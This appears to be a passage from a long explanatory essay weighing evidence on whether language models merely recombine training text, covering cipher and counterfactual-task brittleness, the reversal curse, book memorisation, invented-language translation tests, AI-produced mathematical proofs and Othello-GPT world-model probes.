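BERT's shortcuts came from small or lopsided sets of training examples. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) looked for brittleness that comes from next-token prediction itself. They reasoned that the problem a system developed to solve also affects how it handles other problems. Since a language model developed to predict internet text, they expected it to do better on common tasks than on rare ones, and better when the right answer is probable text, even in tasks where probability should be irrelevant.

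Shift ciphers are a good test. To encode a message, the writer moves every letter forward by a fixed number of places in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. The word "come" turns into the following:

| | c | o | m | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of 13 | p | b | z | r |
| Shift of 2 | e | q | o | g |

To decode the message, the reader moves every letter back by the same number of places. The method is the same for every shift, and if anything a shift of 2 is easier because it takes less counting. But people on internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle hints, and it is about 60 times as common in internet text as a shift of 2.

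McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode 100 ordinary sentences written in a shift cipher, telling them the shift and showing them an example. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent correctly with a shift of 13 and 2 percent with a shift of 2. It correctly decoded "Well, if they don't come, so be it" with a shift of 13, but with a shift of 2 it answered "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it." It also did well on shifts of 1 and 3, which often appear in explanations of ciphers (Julius Caesar used a shift of 3), but scored below 3 percent on all 22 shifts other than 1, 3 and 13. GPT-3.5 decoded 21 percent with a shift of 13 and none with any other shift.

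Other tasks gave similar results for GPT-4:

| Task | First version | Correct | Second version | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
| Calculate a formula | (9/5)*x* + 32 | 33% | (7/5)*x* + 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Sort numbers | Ascending order | 82% | Descending order | 80% |

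The first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so pairs of numbers that fit it are common on the web. The last row is a useful control. Alphabetical order is mentioned about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but the two ways of sorting numbers are mentioned about equally often, and the difference in accuracy between them nearly disappears. The way models split text into tokens doesn't explain the results either, because GPT-4 spelled 99.9 percent of 1,000 single-token words correctly.

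### Why a probable answer wins

The probability of the answer mattered as well. With a shift of 13, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 51 percent on ordinary sentences to 13 percent on jumbled ones such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule, according to which

*P*(output | input) is proportional to *P*(input | output) × *P*(output).

The first factor on the right measures how well a proposed answer fits the enciphered letters, and the second measures how common that answer is in text generally. Only one answer fits a shift cipher exactly, so the first factor should be enough to determine the answer, but a network's estimate of it is never perfect.

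One of the hidden sentences contained the unusual name "Annathon", and GPT-4 turned it into "Annabeth". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model estimates the first factor as 0.9 for "Annathon" and 0.01 for "Annabeth", but that "Annabeth" is a thousand times as common. The products are then in the ratio 0.9 to 10, so "Annabeth" gets about 92 percent of the probability even though "Annathon" fits the letters much better. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system which predicts text well should behave roughly as if it did this calculation, not that a model actually carries it out.

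This explanation makes the effect weaker evidence for the stochastic parrot account, because any learner that combines imperfect evidence with knowledge of what is common will sometimes give a common wrong answer instead of a rare correct one. A person reading a smudged letter, for example, also rightly relies on what the writer is likely to have written.

GPT-4's successes are also hard to explain by copying alone. The jumbled sentences had almost certainly never appeared before, in cipher or in plain English, and their words don't normally go together. A system that relied only on how often words occur together should have got them all wrong, but GPT-4 decoded about one in eight. It may have memorized the enciphered forms of some common words from forums, which would explain part of this success.

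McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder than others for these models. They asked the models for the answer directly in most experiments, and acknowledge that models can do much better if they work through a problem in steps.

### The same tasks with a reasoning model

A year later, the same researchers tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and found that the gap between common and rare tasks had almost closed (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*). On acronyms, o1-preview scored 100 percent with first letters and 99.9 percent with second letters, compared with 3 percent for GPT-4 with second letters.

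Scores that high could hide a remaining difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. They gave o1-preview lists in which every word began with "i", and it sorted them better alphabetically than in reverse. They also used ciphers with less probable answers, and it did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12. Even when its accuracy was the same on both versions of a task, it sometimes used many more reasoning tokens on the rare version. Its accuracy on shift ciphers still depended heavily on the probability of the answer, ranging from 47 percent for the least probable sentences to 92 percent for the most probable.

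Training on reasoning largely removed the dependence on how common a task is, but the dependence on probable answers remained. Dependence on how common a task is gives better evidence that a model lacks a general method, because a system that has one but occasionally makes mistakes in applying it would also do better when the answer is probable, just as someone who knows how to decode a cipher may still misread an odd name.

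*Rashid* (2026) reports a more recent sign of the same tendency, using ciphers that replace each letter with an arbitrary other one. When asked to decipher and translate enciphered Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French, GPT-5.1 consistently guessed that the original language was English. English is the most common language on the web, so the account predicts this guess. But such ciphers are much harder to break than shift ciphers and normally require a lot of text, and a human codebreaker with too little text might make the same guess.

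### Changed rules

Another way to distinguish a general method from a familiar one is to change a rule that nearly all text assumes. Python counts positions from 0, so the character at position 1 of "parrot" is "a". If it counted from 1, that character would be "p". Similarly, 34 + 28 is 62 in ordinary arithmetic but 63 in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8, because 4 + 8 makes one nine with three left over.

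*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu and colleagues, 2023) compared how models did on familiar tasks and on altered ones of this kind. According to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), it used 11 tasks and tested models including GPT-4, Claude and Google's PaLM 2. The models did substantially worse on the altered tasks, even when prompted to reason step by step. Wu and colleagues also included simpler questions to check that a model had understood the new rule. GPT-4 usually passed this check, so misunderstanding the instructions doesn't explain most of its errors.

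In most cases the models still did better than chance on the altered tasks. This counts against the strong reading of the copying claim, because text that follows the altered rules is rare and copying text that follows the usual rules would produce wrong answers. The models seem to have had a partly general ability, along with considerable skill that worked only under the usual rules. People have such skills too. A fast typist will slow down on a keyboard with two keys swapped, despite fully understanding the change.

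These models were from 2023, and o1-preview's results on rare tasks suggest that reasoning training narrows such gaps. Zimmerman and colleagues apply a similar idea to newer models, using instructions for invented languages.

### Facts that work in one direction

Berglund and colleagues (2023) found a failure that looks especially parrot-like and called it the reversal curse. They trained versions of GPT-3 and Llama on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The models could complete the sentence in the order they had learned it, but when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, they were no more likely to give the right name than a random one.

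A similar asymmetry appeared with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son when given only her name.

The account predicts the reversal curse better than most of its rivals. If a model had stored the fact itself, the order of the names shouldn't matter, but a system that has learned which words follow which will answer correctly in only one direction. However, the curse applies to facts a model has to recall from training. If the sentence about Hawthorne is in the prompt, models easily answer the reversed question, so they can infer "B is A" from "A is B", and the failure lies in how they store and retrieve facts.

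People's memories also have a direction. The alphabet is hard to recite backwards, for example, but few people would forget who composed a piece just because the question was reversed. Golovneva and colleagues (2024) largely fixed the problem in their own models by also training them on text in reverse order. Later models that can search the web or list possible answers before choosing one can get around it, even if their weights still store the fact in one direction.

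### Small changes to school mathematics

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024), a study from Apple, tested whether models were recalling the answers to a popular set of school mathematics problems. The researchers turned 100 of the problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They tested more than 20 models, and nearly all did worse on the new versions than on the originals, as would be expected if they had partly memorised the originals. But the strongest models did only slightly worse. GPT-4o lost less than one percentage point, so recall can't have contributed much to its score.

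Adding an irrelevant remark lowered scores far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The kiwis' size doesn't matter, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88, or 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones and got 185. Remarks like this lowered the score of Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini by about 65 points, the largest drop, and that of o1-preview by about 17.

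We would expect a system that has learned the usual pattern of such problems to subtract the five kiwis, since textbook problems rarely contain a number that the solver doesn't need. Schoolchildren have learned the same pattern. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told children that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Most of the children worked out an answer from the two numbers.

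### Long puzzles

Another Apple study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee and colleagues, 2025), tested early reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on puzzles that can be made any size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, or 127 moves for 7 disks and 1,023 for 10.

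The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero on puzzles beyond a certain size. Near that point they began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm didn't help much. Many commentators took this as proof that reasoning models only imitate reasoning.

Critics objected to the study's design. A solution counted only if every move was right, so a low error rate per move can look like a sudden collapse. A model that gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time, independently of the others, will solve the puzzle 88 percent of the time with 7 disks, 36 percent with 10 and 2 percent with 12. For the largest puzzles, the full list of moves wouldn't fit within the 64,000 tokens the models could use. Alex Lawsen pointed out in a reply that models could write a short program that solves the puzzle at any size. He later described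 the reply as a joke that contained mistakes, but it was right about another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river in a boat that holds three, under rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs there is no solution, and the study counted the models as failing those versions.

The objections don't explain all the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong within the first few moves of a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. The researchers suggested that large river crossings are rare on the web, so this failure may also reflect how common the task is.

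The collapse was not a permanent limit on how long a chain of reasoning models can complete. Models have since helped produce formal proofs, including one of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, that require far more correct steps than solving a ten-disk tower.

### Questions that are easy for people

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how brittle models were in November 2026. The test has 544 questions in 136 groups, each with one original question and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same skill. The tasks include counting mugs in a picture, following a formatting rule and putting a list in order. Every model answered each question six times.

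The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. The stricter measure required a model to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. On that measure, the same five models averaged 86 percent, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92 percent.

The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so those numbers don't show how often models fail ordinary questions. People working alone without a calculator got only 91 percent of the original questions right on one try, even though the researchers had removed the ones that stumped people most. Nobody measured how consistent people would be over 16 answers.

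The pattern of errors is more informative than the totals. GPT-6.2 Astra gave 16 correct answers in a row 92 percent of the time. With a single-try accuracy of 97.8 percent, it would have done so only about 70 percent of the time if its errors had been random, so they were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but rarely failed the other three. The models evidently had the skill, and something about that one variant made them fail.

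Across the 12 best models, the original questions were about as hard as the variants. *GSM-Symbolic* reported a different result, but the original questions here were new, so no model could have memorised them.

About 73 percent of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image. Models misjudged a position or direction, or miscounted objects, often by one. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses. More reasoning helped little with visual tasks. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency score fell from 97.5 to 55.1 percent on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 percent on visual tasks.

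### What brittleness is evidence of

A silly mistake may not mean that a system lacks the ability in question. We don't usually draw that conclusion about people. Someone who gets a long multiplication wrong may know the method and have lost track of a digit, and linguists similarly distinguish between a speaker's competence and their performance on a given occasion. In an experiment that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen cite, English speakers read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", and some of them then answered that Jerry had played the violin.

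*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people also do badly on some everyday questions about cause and effect. When participants retried the questions they had got wrong, their answers were moderately consistent, so the errors weren't just lapses of attention. If brittleness were enough to make a system a stochastic parrot, the term would apply to people too.

The kind of brittleness matters more than its presence, because the stochastic parrot account and nearly all its rivals predict that models will do better on what they have met often. Any system that learns from a limited number of examples does, even one that has learned a general rule imperfectly. The accounts differ about how much ability remains once the familiar wording, task or answer is gone. On the strong reading of the copying claim, none should remain, as happened with BERT on the balanced arguments and, nearly,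 with GPT-4 on a shift of 2. An imperfectly learned rule should still work some of the time, and should work better when the model has room to apply it step by step, as o1-preview did with second-letter acronyms.

The account predicted BERT's failures well, and the reversal curse is still one of its best cases. It also predicts that models will answer the familiar version of a question instead of the one they were asked, as current models sometimes do. In a well-known riddle, a surgeon turns out to be a boy's mother. If the riddle is changed to state that the surgeon is his father, a model may still answer "his mother". Kelly and colleagues attribute about 8 percent of wrong answers, or less than 1 percent of all answers, to mistakes of this kind or to accepting a false premise. People made a similar mistake on the same test. When asked about an event that never happened, three out of four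 named a real treaty.

The account explains much less about the errors that now dominate. How often words go together doesn't explain why a model counts five mugs when there are four. A defender could call this a failure of grounding, since the model hasn't properly connected the word "mug" to what is in the picture, but the model has connected them well enough to be off by only one. A person might make the same mistake if one mug were half hidden behind another.

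## Can models do more than recombine text they have seen?

If models only recombine text they have seen, their successes should depend on familiar sequences just as their failures do. Researchers have tested this by measuring how much text models reproduce word for word, and by giving them previously unsolved problems and tasks where familiar sequences lead to the wrong answer.

### Books stored in a model's weights

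Some models contain whole books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 that several developers had used for training. The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each position they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

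*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀,

where each factor is the probability of one correct token, given everything before it. The product shrinks quickly. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 90 percent reproduces the whole passage only about 0.5 percent of the time.

Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if *p* was at least 0.1 percent. To check this threshold, they ran the same test on books published after the Llama 3.1 models had finished training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to 0.1 percent. In one 2025 novel, the highest *p* for any passage was about one in 10 quadrillion. A passage that meets the threshold is therefore almost certainly stored in the model.

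A model stores far more of some books than of others. The table shows what share of the first Harry Potter novel and of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* lies in passages the model would reproduce at least 1 percent or at least 50 percent of the time.

| Model | Harry Potter, 1% | Harry Potter, 50% | *Sandman Slim*, 1% | *Sandman Slim*, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
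| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Llama 3.1 70B generated nearly all 304 pages of the Harry Potter novel, almost word for word, when given only "Mr. and Mrs. D" to start from. The researchers had to add only the chapter headings.

For most of the 200 books, most of the models had memorised little of the text. In a random sample from Books3, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6 percent of passages. These figures are minimums, because a longer prompt can extract more. The researchers could extract about 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from the same model with 50-token prompts and nearly 80 percent with 800-token prompts.

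The copying claim is literally true of some output. When the model reproduces a whole book in order, it is copying more directly than the word "stitching" suggests. But a model can't store all of its training text. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, was trained on about 37 tokens for each of its weights. A stored copy of Harry Potter also doesn't explain how a model answers a question that appears in no book.

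The low average doesn't refute the copying claim either, because nearly every long sentence is new, whether a novelist writes it or a bigram table generates it. A useful test therefore needs a task where recombining familiar sequences gives the wrong answer.

### Writing in invented languages

Zimmerman and colleagues described the rules of invented languages in ordinary English and asked models to write in or translate into those languages, without showing any finished examples. Correct output had to break patterns that hold in almost all English text.

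They tested GPT-4o, the open model OLMo 2, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and the base version of Llama 3 70B, which has had no post-training. They counted Qwen as two models because they ran it both with and without "thinking", in which it writes out its reasoning before answering. Each model produced 50 outputs per rule. They wrote the instructions in three wordings and assigned the wordings at random, although a copying error left one rule with only two.

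The first set of tasks tested whether models merely echo unusual symbols in a prompt. In the first condition, the researchers asked for an ordinary short story. In the second, they listed rare letter pairs such as VF, PX and ZD, said that a language could be built from them, and asked for a story in English. In the third, they gave the same list and asked for a story in that language. The table gives the median share of letter pairs in the output that came from the list. For the first three models, the researchers had removed text that wasn't part of the story.

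| Model | Ordinary story | List given, English requested | List given, new language requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% |
| Qwen, thinking | 0% | 2.1% | 63% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 71% |
| Qwen, not thinking | 0% | 4.2% | 40% |
| Llama 3 base | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

Echoing had some effect, but far too little to explain the last column. Llama was the exception, since its results with the same list didn't differ reliably between the two requests. Still, this family of evidence is the weakest of the three, because the words "in English" are a strong cue for English text, and only the letters can be checked in a language with no vocabulary or grammar.

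In the second family, the models had to write English with an extra, irrelevant verb ending in "-qw" next to each ordinary verb. A correct sentence might be "The cook whistledqw opened the oven." One version of the instructions only called the extra verb irrelevant. The other said it should feel random and be unrelated to the ordinary one. The researchers then used embeddings to measure how similar the paired verbs were.

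In English, verbs that occur close together are usually related. A system that only followed such associations would keep choosing related verbs regardless of its instructions. All five models, including Llama, chose less similar pairs when instructed to make the verbs unrelated. The models varied a good deal in how well they used the "-qw" ending, and they marked fewer verbs correctly when the verbs also had to be unrelated.

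### Translating into digits

The third family of tasks is the most informative because its tasks have right answers. One task is to translate two sentences from invented language A into invented language B. In A, the sentences are "Mary Marypq-gvijw gjyqazkqw. Marypq-gvijw qtoqw." They mean that Mary spoke to her mother and her mother smiled.

The correct translation is "Mary gjyqazkjx pxmqiMary. PxmqiMary qtojx." To reach it, a model has to make several changes:

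- In A the verb comes last, but in B it comes before the object.
- The ending "-qw" marks the past in A and the future in B, where the past takes "-jx".
- B describes relatives by a metaphor of time, so Mary's mother is "she-before-Mary", or "px-mqi-Mary".

Simply copying the verb endings from the prompt would put the whole story in the future.

Another task is harder, because its answer consists of digits and punctuation that don't appear anywhere in the instructions. The researchers spelled the digits out as words, for example by saying that the digit for "eight" means "cat". The models had to translate "Her mother's cat was happy. His cat's father was sad." The first sentence becomes "354075608095!-", where each 0 separates two words and the hyphen ends the sentence:

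| Part | How it is built | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 354 | pronoun, female, possessive | her |
| 756 | parent, female, possessive | mother's |
| 8 | cat | cat |
| 95! | be, past, positive feeling | was happy |

The digit 5 means "female" after a pronoun or a parent but "past" after a verb, so a model also has to track what each 5 follows.

On the first translation task, all five models came closer to the right answer than random strings did. But a model could do that just by repeating text from the prompt, which shares "Mary" and the stems of both verbs with the right answer. On the digit task, which removes this shortcut, the median similarity to the right answer (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.65 for Qwen with thinking, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama. Qwen with thinking also got some translations exactly right.

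### Could the answers have been in the training text?

Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text, the largest with 4.6 trillion tokens, for 19 phrases from their instructions and answers. They found only one, a paraphrase of the rule that zero separates words, and it matched at most four documents in any collection. The matches they examined came from a manual for embroidery software and a forum discussion about email links.

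The researchers also tried to predict the answers by counting, using an infini-gram model. It works like the bigram table but has no fixed limit on how much preceding text it uses. It finds the longest final stretch of the prompt that occurs in a collection of text and predicts whatever usually followed it there. With trillions of tokens to draw on, it is about as close as anyone can get to a literal stochastic parrot. Across 12 versions of the two translation prompts, its most probable next token was part of the right answer only once, and it wasn't the part that should have come next.

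This comparison is strong evidence against the copying claim for Qwen with thinking. Counting sequences gave nothing useful on the digit task, but Qwen usually produced something close to the right translation. The result also counts against the strong reading of the meaning claim, because the meanings of "-jx" and "five" are given only in the instructions, and the model must use them to answer correctly.

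The study provides weaker evidence about base models. Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis fails "even for base-model LLMs", but Llama was the only base model they tested. It showed no reliable sign of following the rule in the story task or the digit task, and repeating the prompt could explain its result on the other translation. The best evidence from Llama is the shift towards unrelated verbs.

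The researchers acknowledge other limits. They tested only a few models, none of them among the strongest available when the study came out in 2026. They examined only output, so they can't tell whether a model failed because it hadn't represented the rule or because it couldn't apply a rule it had represented. They set out to show that some models sometimes do more than follow superficial patterns. A few clear successes can establish this, but the researchers don't claim to have shown reasoning or humanlike understanding. During early trials, they also noticed that ChatGPT seemed to have retained a fragment of one of their rules weeks later, so they can't completely rule out exposure to the rules.

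Their results also explain why the parrot description can seem right. The story in the new language involved only one main rule, but most models did worse on it than on the double verbs, which involved two or three. Zimmerman and colleagues suspect that models have trouble doing something familiar, such as forming a past tense or a word, with symbols they have never used for that purpose. GPT-4's difficulty with rare ciphers fits this explanation.

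### Counting combinations of skills

Another argument against copying is based on the number of ways language skills can be combined. In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) listed language skills, repeatedly picked several at random and asked chatbots to write a text that combined them. For example, they might ask for a few sentences about beekeeping that contain a metaphor, a false dilemma, an understatement, a rhetorical question and an argument by analogy.

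The number of possible requests grows very quickly. With a list of 100 skills, chosen here for illustration, the number of ways to pick *k* of them is 100! / (*k*! (100 − *k*)!):

| Skills combined | Possible combinations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 4,950 |
| 3 | 161,700 |
| 4 | 3,921,225 |
| 5 | 75,287,520 |

If each request also names one of 100 topics, there are about 7.5 billion possible requests for five skills. A training text of 15 trillion tokens contains about 150 billion passages of 100 tokens. If one passage in 10,000 combines five of the listed skills on one of the listed topics, those 15 million passages could cover at most 0.2 percent of the possible requests, so a model that could only reproduce combinations it had seen would nearly always fail.

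Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4 did reasonably well at combining five skills. They called this "suggestive of going beyond" stochastic parrot behaviour, because the model was combining skills in ways it hadn't seen in training.

The argument is suggestive, but its conclusion depends on how many passages in the training text combine several of the skills, which is hard to measure. If one passage in 100 combined five of the skills, the training text could cover up to 20 percent of the requests. A model might also stitch together a text by writing a separate sentence for each skill. The argument is strongest when the text is so short that one sentence has to show several skills. Even then, it rules out only the copying of whole combinations and doesn't show how the model represents each skill.

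### Learning a method from text

A model that isn't reusing the wording of its training text may be reusing the methods described there. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) argues for this explanation. Procedural knowledge is knowledge of how to do something. For example, a web page might work out the slope of the line through the points (1, 2) and (3, 8), which is (8 − 2) / (3 − 1), or 3. A model that learned the method from that page could use it to find the slope of the line through (2, 5) and (6, 13), which is 2, whereas copying the page wouldn't help.

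Finding a similar worked problem in the training text therefore doesn't show that a model copied its answer, just as owning a textbook doesn't show that a student cheated.

*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) separated methods from subject matter by training models on abstract, structured data before training them on ordinary language, code or mathematics. The abstract training improved what the models learned from the ordinary data. Since the abstract data had none of the content of ordinary text, the benefit must have come from something more general than familiar sequences of words. The result concerns how models learn, and doesn't show which method a finished model uses on a particular question.

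A system that only joins word sequences according to how often they go together, such as the bigram table, can't reuse methods, though someone could still describe that reuse as a higher kind of parroting.

### Mathematical results that no text contained

Invented languages are small puzzles, and their designers knew the answers. In 2026, models also solved famous problems whose solutions nobody had written down.

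In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points on a flat surface. The problem is to arrange a given number of points so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a three-by-three grid with unit spacing have 12 such pairs. With many points, a finer grid gives more such pairs. If neighbouring points are a fifth of a unit apart, two points are one unit apart when they are five steps apart along a row, or three steps across and four steps up.

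Erdős conjectured, roughly, that no arrangement could do much better than a grid of this kind, but the model found one that does. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* calls it a clever modification of Erdős's grid. The model built a grid in a many-dimensional space and projected it onto the plane. Instead of whole numbers, it used algebraic integers, a broader class of numbers that includes √2. According to OpenAI, outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it.

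On 6 October, OpenAI published hundreds of further results from an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems, out of about 4,000 that the company had given the model. The model had fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27 percent. For 42 percent there was a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the other results or their proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. Only 21 percent of the results were counterexamples, which a system might find just by trying many cases. Most of the results required a general argument.

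One of them was a faster way to multiply matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The usual method takes about *n*³ steps for two tables with *n* rows and *n* columns. Decades of work had brought the exponent down from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the limit to be 2. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists the new exponent as at most 9/4, or 2.25. In November, as Andreas Maier reported that month, OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4.

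OpenAI's model also proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese site DoNews, explains that waves can focus very intensely but, according to the conjecture, only briefly, so the focusing at a typical moment is much weaker than in the worst case. Three mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The model's proof covers every dimension, and its key step was a new auxiliary equation. OpenAI obtained the proof on 18 October and had a version checked in Lean the next day.

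The same announcement included a proof that the exponential time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis concerns logical formulas whose variables are each true or false. It held that, in the hardest cases, the time needed to find values that make a formula true must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Most researchers believed it, and hundreds of papers assumed it. Lean has checked this proof too.

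These results count against the copying claim in two ways. First, the proofs can't have been in the training text, because specialists would have known about a solution to problems this famous. Second, most people who write about the exponential time hypothesis assume it is true, and most who write about matrix multiplication assume 2 is the likely limit, so a system that followed what people usually write would have pursued the wrong answer to both questions. Zimmerman and colleagues built the same kind of conflict into their invented languages, but here even the experts had the wrong expectation.

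### Did search and proof checkers do the work?

Defenders of the stochastic parrot account can reply that the systems behind these results are more than language models. Developers train them with rewards for correct answers and may run them many times. If a program then discards every wrong proof, a correct one might remain by luck alone.

The extra training puts these systems outside the scope of Bender and Koller's argument, although much of what the rewards strengthen seems to come from pretraining. But people who call current chatbots "just" stochastic parrots can't use this defence, because those chatbots have had the same kinds of training.

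Luck is a poor explanation for these proofs. Lean can reject a bad proof, but it doesn't suggest a good one, so the model still has to find one. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) puts the average result in the October release at about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this comes to between 1 million and 20 million tokens, which they think rules out a search by thousands of agents. If one attempt takes 20,000 tokens, 20 million tokens allow 1,000 attempts. A proof with only 20 decisive steps and ten plausible options at each has 10^20 possible sequences of steps. A thousand random attempts would almost certainly fail, so the model must already strongly favour steps that lead towards a proof.

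The system that produced the Erdős result was even less specialized. OpenAI describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model that was neither trained specifically for mathematics nor set up to search through proof strategies. The model produced the proof while OpenAI was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems.

There is similar evidence about one of the ten results that OpenAI announced in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. It concerned nonsofic groups, objects in abstract algebra whose existence had been an open question. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes Ryan Fedasiuk as saying that two other models, used through their ordinary chat interfaces, had since proved that such groups exist. This evidence is weaker because the people asking already knew that the problem could be solved, which is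 a valuable hint in mathematics.

### Is every proof a recombination?

Another reply is that the results are valid but still recombination, because grids, projections and algebraic integers were all in the literature before the model put them together.

Models do recombine text they have seen, but human mathematics also involves recombination. Mathematicians build proofs from known definitions and techniques, and much of their originality lies in seeing which ones belong together. If recombination includes this, saying that models recombine text doesn't distinguish them from mathematicians.

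In the original definition, a language model "haphazardly" joins sequences it has seen. Each step of a proof must follow from earlier ones, and a step that merely tends to appear in such a place will fail the check. The strong reading of the copying claim is therefore false of current reasoning models. The weaker, less specific claim that output follows learned probabilities is compatible with every result described here, because it leaves largely open what those probabilities depend on.

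The strong reading of the meaning claim is not much better supported. A model can translate "was happy" into "95!" or use a newly defined equation correctly only if the definition determines what comes next. Its processing then depends on what the symbols stand for, at least in the sense of how they relate to other symbols. These abilities don't require contact with anything outside language, since a system with no connection to the sea can still produce a correct proof about waves. They are therefore compatible with the modest reading of the meaning claim and with the view that models lack grounding.

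Proofs also provide almost no evidence about intent, since a proof can be valid whether or not anyone meant to convince a reader with it. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) describes the new manuscripts as "raw research data" and reports that the company asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. For the exponential time hypothesis, those experts include Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose it. These readers may be working out a meaning that nobody intended, as Bender thinks readers of machine text always do. But they aren't supplying the logic, which Lean had checked before they began.

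## Do models trained only on sequences learn the world behind them?

A model's output can show that it does more than copy, but not what information it represents internally. A chatbot's training text covers too much for anyone to check the model's internal activity against everything the text describes, so researchers have trained small models on sequences from worlds they know completely, such as a board game or a street grid. These models are the closest laboratory version of Bender and Koller's octopus, as if A and B played a board game over the telegraph and the octopus, which has never seen a board, picked up only the moves.

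### Othello without a board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times during a game, so working out the board from a list of moves takes some effort.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on such lists and called it Othello-GPT. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc (the other four are occupied from the start). The model never received the rules, a picture of the board or any hint that C4 is next to B4. One version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Another trained on human tournament games, of which the researchers had only about 140,000.

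On games it hadn't seen, the random-game version's top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for the tournament version and 93 percent for an untrained network. To test whether the model had just memorised games, the researchers trained another one without any game that started with C5, one of the four possible openings. Its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02 percent of the time.

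Li and colleagues then trained probes to identify whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified about 1.7 percent of the squares. The same kind of probe misclassified about 26 percent on an untrained network, so most of the information must have come from training the network.

### Changing the board inside the network

To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues kept the list of moves the same and adjusted the model's activations until the probe's output for a chosen square changed to a disc of the other colour. If the model uses an internal board to predict moves, its predictions should now be legal on the altered board, even where they would be illegal in the actual game.

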